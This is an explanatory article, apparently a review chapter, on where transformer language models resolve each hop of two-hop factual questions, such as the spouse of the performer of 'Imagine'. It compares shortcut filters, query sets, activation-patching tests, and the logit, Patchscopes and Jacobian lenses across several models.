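# Where a language model resolves each hop of a two-hop factual question: token positions and layers

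## Two-hop queries, token positions and layers

A two-hop factual query is a question whose answer depends on two linked facts. For example, completing the sentence "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" takes the facts that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono. The sentence names only the song, but a large language model, a program that continues text one piece at a time, can produce "Yoko Ono" without first writing "John Lennon". If the model does identify Lennon first, that step happens inside the network, and researchers have tried to find out where. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), who use this example in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for where a model performs each of the two lookups.

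The song is the head entity of the query, John Lennon is the bridge entity and Yoko Ono is the answer entity. The phrase "the performer of Imagine" refers to the bridge entity without naming it. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, call such a phrase a descriptive mention.

"Where" has two coordinates. One is a position in the sentence, which the model handles as a row of tokens (words or pieces of words). The other is depth, since the model processes every token through a stack of layers. Split at the spaces, the query has eight tokens:

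| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | spouse | of | the | performer | of | Imagine | is |
| Role | | | | | | | mention-end token | final token |

Real models often split a rare name into several tokens, in which case the mention-end token is the last of them. The answer can also span several tokens. Because a model predicts one token at a time, an experiment that checks the next token for "Yoko Ono" may be checking only for "Yoko". In this query, the mention-end token is also the last token of the head entity's name, but only because of the word order. In "Imagine's performer's spouse is", the song comes first and the description ends later.

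### What the architecture allows

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and update it layer by layer. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) arrange the hidden states in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. For Gemma-3-4B-it, the small Google model they study, the grid has 34 rows and each cell holds 2,560 numbers. The eight-token query therefore has 272 cells where a lookup might take place.

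Each layer adds two things to the hidden state it receives:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a_i^{(l)}$ comes from attention, which collects information from other positions, weighting some more than others. The term $m_i^{(l)}$ comes from the multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which works on each position separately. Information at "Imagine" can therefore reach "is" only through attention. Because each layer adds to the old state instead of replacing it, what one layer adds tends to remain available to later layers.

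The most important restriction for this subject is the causal mask, which limits attention at position $i$ to positions 1 through $i$, so a token cannot use information from later tokens. Changing one cell of the grid can affect only higher cells, in the same column or in columns to its right.

Some conclusions don't require an experiment. At position 6 the model has processed only "The spouse of the performer of", which fits any number of people. It may favour a famous one, but it can't identify the bridge entity until the description ends at position 7. The prediction comes from the top layer at position 8, so whatever the model works out at "Imagine" has to pass to the final token at some layer. Attention in one layer works on the output of the layer below. If a 32-layer model first represents John Lennon at the mention-end token in layer 20, the final token can't receive that information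 before layer 21, which leaves at most twelve layers to find his spouse.

The mask lets the mention-end token, at position 7, draw on "spouse" and "performer" as well as the song, so the model could compute the answer there too. The final token adds only the word "is". Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, found signs of this on two-hop questions. At the last token of the head entity in Llama 3 8B, they could recover the bridge entity from layer 4.61 on average and the answer entity from layer 5.20. In the older GPT-J, they could recover the answer slightly earlier than the bridge, at layer 3.81 compared with 4.35. Readings from such early layers are noisy, and they don't show that the model uses the information recovered.

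The final token could instead attend to the song and both relation words and carry out both lookups itself. Or, as Biran and colleagues point out, a model could treat "spouse of the performer of" as a single relation and never represent John Lennon. The architecture permits all of these arrangements, so we need measurements to tell which one a model uses.

### The earlier account of single facts

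When researchers began measuring two-hop queries in 2024, they already had an account of how models recall a single fact. It came from studies in 2022 and 2023 of models that were small and old even then.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. They gave it prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. Then they ran each prompt again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually made the model miss the right answer ("Seattle"). In a third run, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its original value. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.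 States at the prompt's final token in the last layers also had strong effects, as expected, since the prediction is made there, but the effect at the subject's last token was a new finding. MLP sublayers accounted for most of that effect, since restoring their output recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how the fact gets from that site to the output, using the same GPT-2 model and the 28-layer GPT-J. In one experiment they prevented the final token from attending to the subject across a band of neighbouring layers. In the middle-to-upper layers this cut the probability of the right answer by as much as 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, reduced it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers. They also converted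 the hidden state at the subject's last token into a ranked list of words. For "Joe Montana", the list from GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper half of the network, nearly half of the top fifty words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject, and switching off the early MLP sublayers reduced that share by about 88%.

From this they drew a three-step account:

1. Early MLP sublayers gather many facts about the subject at its last token.
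2. The relation passes to the final token.
3. Attention at the final token uses the relation to extract the one attribute the prompt asks for.

The last step involves selection. When attention visibly delivered the answer, the answer ranked first in what attention added to the final token, but only about 1,000th, on average, in the subject's hidden state.

Biran and colleagues extended this account to two hops, supposing that a model runs the same extraction procedure twice, once for the performer and once for the spouse. Yang and colleagues looked for the bridge entity at the last token of the descriptive mention because the single-fact studies had found the last token of a subject to be very important. A search at only two positions can't detect processing at others.

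Later work complicates the single-fact account. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported differences between the layers that restoration tests identify and the layers where editing a model's weights best changes a fact. It also notes that these tests usually restore several adjacent layers at once (five by default in its own experiments), so any single layer number is somewhat approximate. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the older tests on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in models built on Qwen, early attention contributed more at the subject's last token than the MLP sublayers did.

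The idea that a model retrieves a fact at a single layer has held up worst. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest set of layers that must process an entity before the model can give the right attribute. For most facts, the attribute was fully available by the early-to-middle layers, much as in the older account. But retrieving it took several layers, often with gaps between them, and for most facts a different, deeper set also worked. The subject's last token has held up better as a location, though it isn't the only one. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts where a date decides which fact is correct. In four open models, it found a route through the subject's last token and a parallel one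 in which the final token picks up the date directly, and most queries used both.

### Three meanings of "resolved"

Hochman and colleagues complain that "retrieval" has no clear definition, and "resolved" has the same trouble. When a paper reports that a model resolves the first hop at a given position and layer, it may mean any of these:

- **The bridge entity is decodable there.** Some reading method recovers "John Lennon" from the hidden state. The logit lens does it by applying the model's output layer early, and Patchscopes by having the model describe the state in words.
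- **Inserting the bridge entity there restores the answer.** The model runs on a query about another song, say "Thriller". The experimenter replaces the hidden state at the mention-end token with one that represents John Lennon, and the model answers "Yoko Ono".
- **Removing the bridge entity there destroys the answer.** The model runs on the original query, the experimenter overwrites the state at "Imagine" with the one from the "Thriller" query, and "Yoko Ono" disappears.

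*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes insertion as a test of what is sufficient to restore a behaviour and removal as a test of what is necessary to maintain it. Passing one test does not imply passing the other.

Suppose, for example, that in a twelve-layer model the bridge entity, John Lennon, becomes decodable at the mention-end token after layer 3. The final token takes information from that position through attention in layer 6 and again in layer 9, and the model arrives at Yoko Ono only if it retrieves John Lennon both times. The three tests would then give the following results.

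| Hidden state at the mention-end token | Bridge decodable? | Insertion restores the answer? | Removal destroys the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layers 1–2 | no | yes | yes |
| After layers 3–5 | yes | yes | yes |
| After layers 6–8 | yes | no | yes |
| After layers 9–12 | yes | no | no |

Inserting the bridge entity after layer 6 is too late, because the first transfer has already carried the wrong performer. Removal still does damage until layer 8, because the second transfer hasn't happened yet. The bridge entity first appears at layer 3, can arrive as late as layer 5, and is needed until layer 8, so even for one model, the correct layer to report depends on which of these is measured. The top row is also easy to misread, because removal there destroys the answer by wiping out the song, before any bridge entity exists.

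If instead either transfer is enough by itself, insertion works as late as layer 8 and removal stops mattering after layer 5. The two tests have swapped results, even though John Lennon appears at the same point as before. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point with logic gates. When a result needs two components together, removing either one disrupts it, but inserting only one doesn't produce it. When either component is enough, inserting one produces the result, but removing only one doesn't disrupt it. Backup components of this kind are common enough in real models to matter.

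Real measurements from two tests diverge in the same way, so a layer number from one is a poor guide to the other. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran both tests on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers. Inserting the model's own representation of the true bridge entity at the end of the description helped in layers 2 to 10 and failed at late layers. Cutting later tokens off from that position became nearly harmless only from layer 24 onwards.

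In the MicroLens study, different tests also gave different results about position. For queries such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", where Texas is the bridge entity, the state was typically decodable at the city's name from layer 7 with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), but only from layer 22 with the logit lens, across 25 questions about US cities. Replacing Texas with California at "Dallas" in layer 21 changed the model's answer to California's capital, and edits of this kind succeeded for 92% of 40 pairs of cities. Texas was also decodable at the final token, from layer 23, but the same replacement there almost never produced the new capital (8% of pairs at most). On the Dallas question the model answered "California", so the edit evidently had an effect but did not lead to a second lookup. This evidence comes from one small model and one sentence pattern, but it is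 a clear case of a bridge entity that is decodable at two positions and used to find the capital at only one.

### The usual map

Biran and colleagues proposed the account that most later work starts from. In the early layers, the model identifies the bridge entity at the mention-end token. In the middle layers, information about the bridge entity moves to the final token, where the model finds the answer entity in the later layers. In the running example, the model identifies "John Lennon" at "Imagine" in the early layers and "Yoko Ono" at "is" in the later layers. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) give much the same account in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning. Their main qualification is that a model can take a shortcut, linking the head entity directly to the answer without identifying the bridge.

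This map combines claims about position, depth, order and dependence, since the answer is supposed to come after the bridge and because of it. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. Biran and colleagues expected other pathways to exist, and they did not trace how the relations enter the computation, so the map omits the word "spouse", which the second lookup can hardly work without. Yang and colleagues likewise expected the real process to spread over more layers and tokens than they had measured. Liu and colleagues dispute the order. They found that in chains of three or four facts, the answer can become decodable before a bridge entity on which it supposedly depends.

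## Choosing queries on which a location can be measured

The usual map describes what happens when a model performs both lookups, but a correct answer doesn't show that it performed them. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a query about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The query ends in "the country of", the bridge entity is 1984, and the answer is the United States. A model could recall both facts. It could also link Johansson directly to the United States because the two names often appeared together in its training data, or it might favour the United States after the words "the country of", whoever the sentence is about.

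Tao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *REALHOP*, found the same problem in questions that supply the facts in a long text. They removed the evidence for particular hops and counted how often a model then got a question wrong that it had previously answered correctly. They concluded that a coherent chain of facts and a correct answer do not by themselves establish multi-hop reasoning.

Shortcuts can shift the measured layers. Suppose a model performs two lookups on 70% of the queries it answers correctly, and the answer first becomes decodable at layer 20. On the other 30% it takes a shortcut, and the answer first becomes decodable at layer 10. The average is 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 10 = 17, a layer at which neither process produces the answer.

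Zahedi and colleagues saw something like this mixture in Gemma-3-4B-it. For questions about US cities, the state became decodable at the final token in an earlier layer than the capital in 92% of cases. For matching questions about cities elsewhere, the capital appeared at the same layer as the country or earlier in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised a link from city to capital. But when they swapped the country represented at the city's name for another, the model gave the new country's capital for 98% of pairs. The model can therefore evidently use the country, and the early capital may come from a memorised link that runs alongside the two lookups.

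Yang and Kassner's team also estimated how much shortcuts inflate success. They built two query sets with almost the same mix of relations, but took precautions against shortcuts in only one. On each set they measured latent composability, which is the share of two-hop queries a model answers correctly when it knows both single facts. Latent composability was about a third as high in the set with precautions. If looking up the two facts in sequence works equally often on both sets, about two thirds of the correct answers in the set without precautions came from shortcuts, guesses or steps the model wrote out. The gap is too large to ignore, but this assumption may be wrong, since the facts in the set without precautions could be easier to combine for other reasons.

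### Two shortened prompts

Biran and colleagues built their queries from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They started from well-documented bridge entities, attached one fact leading to each and one leading from it, and turned each pair into a sentence with hand-written templates. This gave them 82,020 two-hop queries. They then tested every model on two shortened versions of each query:

1. **Without the head entity:** "The spouse of the performer is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably just naming a famous person.
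2. **Without the first relation:** "The spouse of Imagine is". A model that still answers "Yoko Ono" may have a strong association between the song and her.

If either version produced the answer, they discarded the query for that model. The numbers of remaining queries are below, along with the two smaller subsets they then examined.

| Model | Share removed | Left after filtering | Correct subset | Incorrect subset |
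|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 14% | 70,625 | 388 | 351 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 13% | 70,972 | 554 | 413 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 13% | 71,569 | 379 | 371 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 14% | 70,334 | 656 | 595 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11% | 73,058 | 173 | 202 |
| Pythia 12B | 10% | 74,056 | 172 | 372 |

The filters removed only 10–14% of the queries, but the models did not necessarily answer the rest by two lookups. A model with no information about "Imagine" fails both shortened prompts, so the filters keep the query.

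Yang and colleagues object that this procedure overlooks direct links between the head entity and the answer. That seems a little harsh, since the second prompt is meant to catch such links, but it can miss some. A model might have memorised a sentence about "the wife of the performer of Imagine" and need the word "performer" to recall it. Such a model could answer the full query in one step and still fail on "The spouse of Imagine is", because songs don't have spouses. The filter can also discard a query that the model answers by two lookups, since the model might interpret the second prompt as asking for the singer's spouse and look up first Lennon and then Ono.

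### The correct and incorrect subsets

From the remaining queries, Biran and colleagues drew two groups for each model. A query could enter the correct subset if the model answered "Yoko Ono" to the full query and "John Lennon" to "The performer of Imagine is", even if it failed to complete "The spouse of John Lennon is". A query could enter the incorrect subset if the model completed both single-fact prompts correctly but answered the full query wrongly. These failures are more puzzling than those where the model lacks one of the facts.

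The two groups therefore differ in more than their outcome. Only the correct subset can include queries where the model fails the second fact when asked it alone, and a right answer to such a query may reflect a shortcut that neither filter removed. A difference in layers between the two groups could partly come from how the queries were selected.

They also limited how many queries each type of bridge entity could contribute, taking at most 100 per type for the correct subset and 50 for the incorrect one. Where a type had fewer, they took them all. These limits keep common types from dominating the subsets, but some types still contribute fewer queries than others. For LLaMA 3 70B, the 595 incorrect queries must cover at least twelve types at 50 per type. If twelve types had each reached the limit of 100 correct queries, the correct subset would have had at least 1,200 queries, but it has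 656.

The later *Bridge Routing Heads* (Kim, Choe and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter filter on 82,020 items constructed in the same way, in five languages. It kept an item for a given model and language only if the model got both single facts right in that language and failed both shortened prompts in all five. For Llama 3.1 70B in English, that left 10,059 items, about 12% of the total. So even for a large model, most queries that pass a shortcut filter alone probably involve a fact the model can't supply. Llama answered only 3,538 (35%) of the 10,059 two-hop questions correctly, even though it got both single facts right for all of them.

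### What other query sets control

Yang and colleagues made **TwoHopFact** for their earlier study of latent reasoning. Its strength is breadth, with 45,595 prompts covering 52 types of fact composition, such as "mother of song's singer". They removed prompts from the larger types so that none makes up more than 8% of the set, and no single bridge entity dominates any type.

They included both correct and incorrect answers because they wanted to detect a two-step process even where it doesn't decide the output. They tested whether changing the prompt to describe the bridge entity makes that entity more prominent inside the model. For example, they checked whether Stevie Wonder became more prominent when the prompt said "the singer of 'Superstition'" instead of "the singer of 'Thriller'". This comparison controls for a constant bias towards Stevie Wonder, but it doesn't rule out that the model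 reaches the answer by another route.

Some prompts contain their own answer. The correct completion of "The president of Somalia was born in the country of" is "Somalia", and the founder of the organisation led by CEO Vasily Levanov, the answer to another prompt, is Vasily Levanov himself. If the answer is decodable at the final token of such a prompt, the model may have copied it from the prompt.

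**MQuAKE.** Researchers first built this benchmark to test whether edits to a model's knowledge carry over to related questions. It has chains of up to four hops, several wordings for each question and a record of every intermediate fact, so Liu and colleagues could use it to look beyond two hops. They sorted the questions for each model into three groups:

- *Correct:* the model answers the multi-hop question and every single-hop question.
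- *Incorrect:* it answers every single-hop question but fails the multi-hop one.
- *Missing:* it fails the multi-hop question and at least one single-hop question.

For Llama 3 8B, the two-hop questions divided into 609 correct, 420 incorrect and 301 missing. These groups exclude questions that the model answers correctly despite failing one of the single facts, which Liu and colleagues call shortcuts. Excluding them gives a cleaner correct group than the one in *Hopping Too Late*, which doesn't check the second fact. But the split doesn't separate out cases where a model knows every fact in a chain and still answers without using them. Longer chains also leave few cases to study. GPT-J answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly along with all their single facts, compared with 275 for Llama 3 8B.

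Shi used chains from the same benchmark to find the reading window, the span of layers in which later positions read the bridge entity from the mention-end token, but selected the chains differently for each end of the window. To find where reading starts, Shi inserted the bridge entity into 120 or 200 chains per model without checking that the model knew the second fact. Even with the bridge entity named in the prompt, the models answered only 22–34% of these correctly, so an insertion could not be expected to do much better. To find where reading ends, Shi used 242 to 277 chains per model that the model answered correctly.

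This second set also shows that a correct answer does not guarantee that the model resolved the first hop at the mention-end token. Shi blocked later positions from attending to that token from an early layer onwards, and 52–60% of the correct answers stayed correct. The model may have used shortcuts, or it may have collected the head entity and the relations from other tokens and performed both lookups later.

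Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a shortcut-resistant set of 7,232 queries. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public training corpora and kept a query only if no document mentioned both the head entity and the answer under any of their names. They also removed queries where the head entity's name reveals the bridge entity, as "University of Washington" does for the United States. When testing a model, they excluded queries it could answer without the head entity and queries where it wrote the bridge entity before the answer.

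"Imagine" and Yoko Ono must appear together in many documents, so this filter would reject the running example. Nobody can rule out from the training data that models answer it by a shortcut, though the co-occurrence doesn't prove that they do. The same check on an older set of questions about celebrities found the head entity and the answer together in at least one document for 85% of the questions.

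Of these sets, SOCRATES protects best against a direct link, but its protection is still approximate. Most developers don't publish their training data, and a model may have seen documents that the search didn't cover. When the team used Google Search to exclude more queries with a country as the bridge, composability fell by only about 3% in relative terms. OLMo 7B's training data is public, so the team could examine the training sequences themselves. Among 110 queries where the model knew both facts at some point in training and was unlikely to be guessing, it answered 13 correctly at some point. This is good evidence that two lookups can happen without a shortcut, but 13 queries are far too few to map which layers resolve each hop.

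The filter also changes the mix of queries. The bridge entity is a year in 6,975 of the 7,232 queries and a country in only 166. The best models of 2024 combined the facts in over 80% of the country queries and about 6% of the year queries. An overall figure for SOCRATES therefore mostly reflects the year queries, which models usually fail.

### What a study has to report

A location found with one template may depend on that template. TwoHopFact has one template per relation, while SOCRATES draws each query from sixteen combinations of templates. The scoring rule also affects which queries count as answered. Shi counted an answer as correct if it appeared anywhere in a short output, for either of two phrasings. By that rule, Qwen2.5-7B answered 54% of 213 two-hop questions from its original knowledge. It answered 35% under a stricter rule, which required the answer in the first clause and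 rejected outputs that named the bridge entity. The stricter rule is safer for localisation, because a model that writes the bridge entity "John Lennon" before the answer "Yoko Ono" is not predicting the answer at the final token of the prompt.

A model counts as knowing a single fact if it answered a particular prompt correctly. Kim and colleagues kept 4,101 items for Qwen 2.5 72B in English but 8,960 in Spanish. Their shortcut check covered all five languages at once, so the whole difference comes from the single-fact questions. The model probably doesn't know twice as many of these facts in Spanish; more likely, the prompts or the accepted answers worked better in one language. A study should state which facts it tested and with what wording. If it compares correct and incorrect groups, it should apply the same requirement to both.

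An average over types of fact can hide large differences between them. In the TwoHopFact study, at most 12 of the 52 types showed strong evidence of both hops in any one test. Capping the number of queries per type helps balance the sample, but separate results for each type are more informative, provided each type has enough queries.

Most localisation studies look mainly at queries the model answers correctly, which is sensible because a second lookup that never happened can't be located. But the results then cover only those queries. For Llama 3.1 70B, that would be about a third of the English questions for which the model has both facts. Selecting correct answers can also change which layers are identified. In four of Biran and colleagues' six models, the bridge entity first became decodable somewhat later, on average, in the incorrect subset. If late resolution causes some of the failures,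 as they propose, then selecting correct answers favours queries where the bridge entity appears early, and the first hop will seem to resolve earlier than it does across all the queries whose facts the model knows.

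## Finding the layer at which the bridge entity appears

With a suitable set of queries, a researcher can search the hidden states at the mention-end token for the bridge entity, one layer at a time. In the running example, the researcher decodes the vector at "Imagine" after layer 1, then after layer 2, and so on, until the result is John Lennon. The main methods for turning a hidden state into words can give very different layers, even for the same model.

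### The logit lens

To predict the next token, a model normalises the hidden state from its top layer and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies this last step to a hidden state from a lower layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h^{(l)}) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(h^{(l)})\right)$$

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities over the whole vocabulary, as if the model had stopped at layer $l$. The researcher then checks how high the bridge entity's name ranks.

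Yang and colleagues read the mention-end token this way. Their measure, the entity recall score, is the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. For John Lennon, that token would be only "John".

The logit lens needs no training and only one matrix multiplication per hidden state. Its weakness is that it relies on lower layers storing a concept in the same direction as the output does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the readings favour some tokens over others, are unreliable in early layers and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The lens also scores single tokens, so it can't directly score an entity whose name spans several.

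### Patchscopes

Biran and colleagues chose Patchscopes instead, which uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on the two-hop query and save the hidden state at "Imagine" after one layer, the source layer.
2. Run the same model on an unrelated prompt made of short entity descriptions. It begins "Syria: Syria is a country in the Middle East", continues in the same pattern with Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, and ends with the placeholder "x".
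3. At one layer of this run, the target layer, replace the hidden state at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text. The pattern encourages it to name the entity that the inserted vector represents and add a short description.
5. Do this for every target layer, sampling three continuations each time. If any of them names John Lennon, count the bridge entity as decodable at that source layer.

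The results include only the source layer. In a 32-layer model, there are 32 × 3 = 96 attempts per source layer and about 3,000 per query.

Patchscopes can recover a full name of any length. Biran and colleagues also argue that if the model can extract the entity from a hidden state in this prompt, it can probably extract it while answering the two-hop query. That is reasonable, but the inserted state passes through further layers before the model writes anything, and those layers may help identify the entity. Suppose the state at "Imagine" after layer 5 contains the song and the word "performer" but not yet the performer. The remaining layers of the second run could look up John Lennon, and he would count as decodable at layer 5 even if the original run identified him only at layer 9. The first layer at which Patchscopes decodes the bridge entity therefore shows when the state contains enough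 information for the model to name it, but the original run may not identify the entity until a later layer.

### First-hop results in six models

Earlier studies had traced a complete two-hop route only in fairly small models trained on artificial data. Biran and colleagues were the first to trace one in large pretrained models. Their results at the mention-end token are below. The mean first decodable layer includes only queries where Patchscopes recovered the bridge entity.

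| Model | Layers | Correct: decodable | Correct: mean first layer | Incorrect: decodable | Incorrect: mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 56% | 8.9 | 41% | 9.1 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 49% | 7.7 | 48% | 7.4 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 46% | 8.9 | 46% | 11.9 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 63% | 27.1 | 57% | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 75% | 5.4 | 78% | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 73% | 5.0 | 61% | 6.3 |

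In all six models, the bridge entity typically appears within about the first third of the layers. This is the main evidence for the first part of the usual map. Patchscopes often recovered the bridge entity even when the model went on to give a wrong answer. Many failures therefore probably happen after the first hop.

In only four of the six models does the bridge entity appear later in the incorrect subset. The delay is three layers in LLaMA 3 8B but only 0.2 layers in LLaMA 2 7B, although the share of decodable cases in LLaMA 2 7B falls by 15 percentage points.

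For LLaMA 2 13B, Biran and colleagues also plotted the successful readings on a heat map of source layer against target layer. The successes form two hot spots, one for hidden states from early source layers and one for states from later source layers. The later states worked almost only when inserted after the final layer of the second run. No layers remain there to process the vector, so the model can only convert it into a token, which is close to what the logit lens does.

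The heat map suggests that the mention-end token holds the bridge entity in two forms. In early layers, the name is not among the top tokens of a logit-lens reading, but the model can produce it if further layers process the state. In late layers, the name is almost ready for output. States from late layers rarely yield the name when inserted into lower layers, perhaps because those layers cannot process a vector in that form. The first decodable layer records only the earliest success for each query, so it depends almost entirely on the early hot spot.

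### Why the logit lens points to later layers

Yang and colleagues found that signs of the bridge entity at the same token grew stronger with depth. Using the altered prompts described earlier, such as "Thriller" in place of "Superstition", they counted how often the recall score was higher for the prompt that described the bridge entity than for the altered one. In LLaMA 2 7B, this share peaked at 71% in layer 31, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they changed the relation instead of the song, for example from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of", the share peaked at 63% in layer 20.

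This appears to contradict an average first appearance at layer 8.9 in the same model, but the two studies measured different things. Yang and colleagues number the layers from 0, so layer 31 is the top layer, where the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the token after "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition'". The sentence could continue with "Stevie Wonder" in apposition, and a high score means that the model gives this continuation a higher probability. The peak therefore shows where the model is most likely to output the name next. A top-layer state at this position comes too late to reach the final token, so any first-hop result used in the answer must come from lower layers. The late hot spot in the Patchscopes heat map is much the same kind of signal.

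Shi found a much sharper contrast using 1,302 facts about who wrote a work, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could answer. At the end of "*S* was written by", where *S* is the title, the logit lens ranked the author among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts at layer 26. Shi then used the prompt "The person who wrote *S* died in", where the author is the bridge entity. At the end of "The person who wrote *S*", the author was in the top ten for at most 0.1% of the facts at any layer from 8 to 26.

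The result is compatible with the 71% in the TwoHopFact study because a top-ten ranking is a far stricter requirement than that study's, which counted any increase over the altered prompt. A rise in the probability of "Stevie" from 0.00001 to 0.00002 would count as a success there, even if thousands of tokens ranked above it.

A model can also hold the bridge entity in a form that the logit lens doesn't detect. At the end of "The person who wrote *S*", the next word is "died", so the model has no reason to prepare the author's name for output. It needs the author in a form that attention can carry to later positions. Suppose that the hidden state is

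$$h = \alpha u + r,$$

where $u$ is the direction that represents the author, $\alpha$ is the strength of that representation and $r$ is everything else. Leaving out normalisation, the logit lens scores the author's name by multiplying $h$ with the name's output vector $w$:

$$w \cdot h = \alpha\,(w \cdot u) + w \cdot r$$

If $u$ is at right angles to $w$, then $w \cdot u = 0$ and the score doesn't depend on how strongly the state represents the author. An attention head multiplies the state by its own matrix $V$ before passing it on, and $w \cdot Vu$ can be large. The second lookup could then use an author who never appears in the ranking.

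Other experiments by Shi support this possibility. In one, Shi taught three models new facts by training the hidden state at the end of the description to match a chosen target. When the target was the model's own hidden state for the new entity's name in a neutral sentence, the models answered 62–71% of the two-hop questions that depended on the new fact. They answered only 22–23% when the target was the name's output vector, which the logit lens uses to detect the name. A bridge entity in the form the logit lens detects was therefore of little use for the second lookup.

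Shi also compared hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B before teaching it anything. At layer 24, the state at the end of the description was closer to the model's own representation of the true bridge entity than to that of a false alternative in 77% of 213 questions, compared with about 50% expected by chance. This is fairly weak evidence, because the true entity may be closer only because it is related to the head entity, and the questions were not the ones about authors. But it suggests that some information about the bridge entity is present in a model where the logit lens detects almost none.

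Shi instead explains the 0.1% by proposing that the model has stored the author as an answer to output and often fails to form a usable representation of the author at the description. This is probably true of many of the facts, since inserting a better representation of the author at layer 8 raised accuracy on 758 two-hop questions from 27% to 39%. But the model answered 27% correctly without the insertion. Some of those answers may have come from shortcuts or from lookups at later positions. Unless nearly all of them did, the model must have represented the bridge entity in some cases where the logit lens missed it.

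The logit lens sometimes works at this position. In Gemma-3-4B-it, it recovered the US state at the name of a city, though fifteen layers later than the Jacobian lens did. Failing to find the bridge entity with the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the model skipped the first hop.

### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens is an attempt to correct the logit lens for changes in representation from layer to layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it and tested it mainly on Claude models made by Anthropic, where they work. It replaces all the layers above layer $l$ with a single matrix:

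$$J_l = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right]$$

The fraction describes how a tiny change in the hidden state at position $t$ in layer $l$ would change the top-layer state at position $t'$, which may be the same position or a later one. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this over positions and over 1,000 ordinary text sequences. The average reflects what a direction tends to make the model write in general and leaves out how one particular prompt uses it. To read a hidden state, they multiply by this matrix before applying the usual output step:

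$$\text{Jacobian lens}(h_l) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l h_l)\right)$$

If $J_l$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Estimating the matrices takes some computation, but researchers do it only once per model, and matrices estimated from just ten sequences outperformed the logit lens.

Including later positions in the Jacobian lens matters a great deal for finding bridge entities. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written by an outside researcher at Anthropic's request, illustrates this with "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model already retrieves basketball at "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. The logit lens favours words that could come next, whereas the Jacobian lens also gives weight to words that the hidden state makes more likely later on. In tests by Gurnee and colleagues,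 versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens. Similarly, the bridge entity John Lennon can matter at "Imagine" because a text that mentions the song may well name him a few words later.

On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the Jacobian lens recovered "spider" in the intermediate layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Neither the Jacobian lens nor the logit lens gave meaningful readings in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues renumber the layers from 0 to 100 to compare models of different depths. On this scale, the Jacobian lens began recovering intermediate concepts at about 38 and the logit lens at about 62, and their readings became the same towards the output.

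On one two-hop prompt with the answer "red", the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The tuned lens, an older method that trains a separate linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output, gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. It predicts the output so well that it doesn't show the intermediate step, so a researcher who relied on it would place the answer at an earlier layer than the bridge entity.

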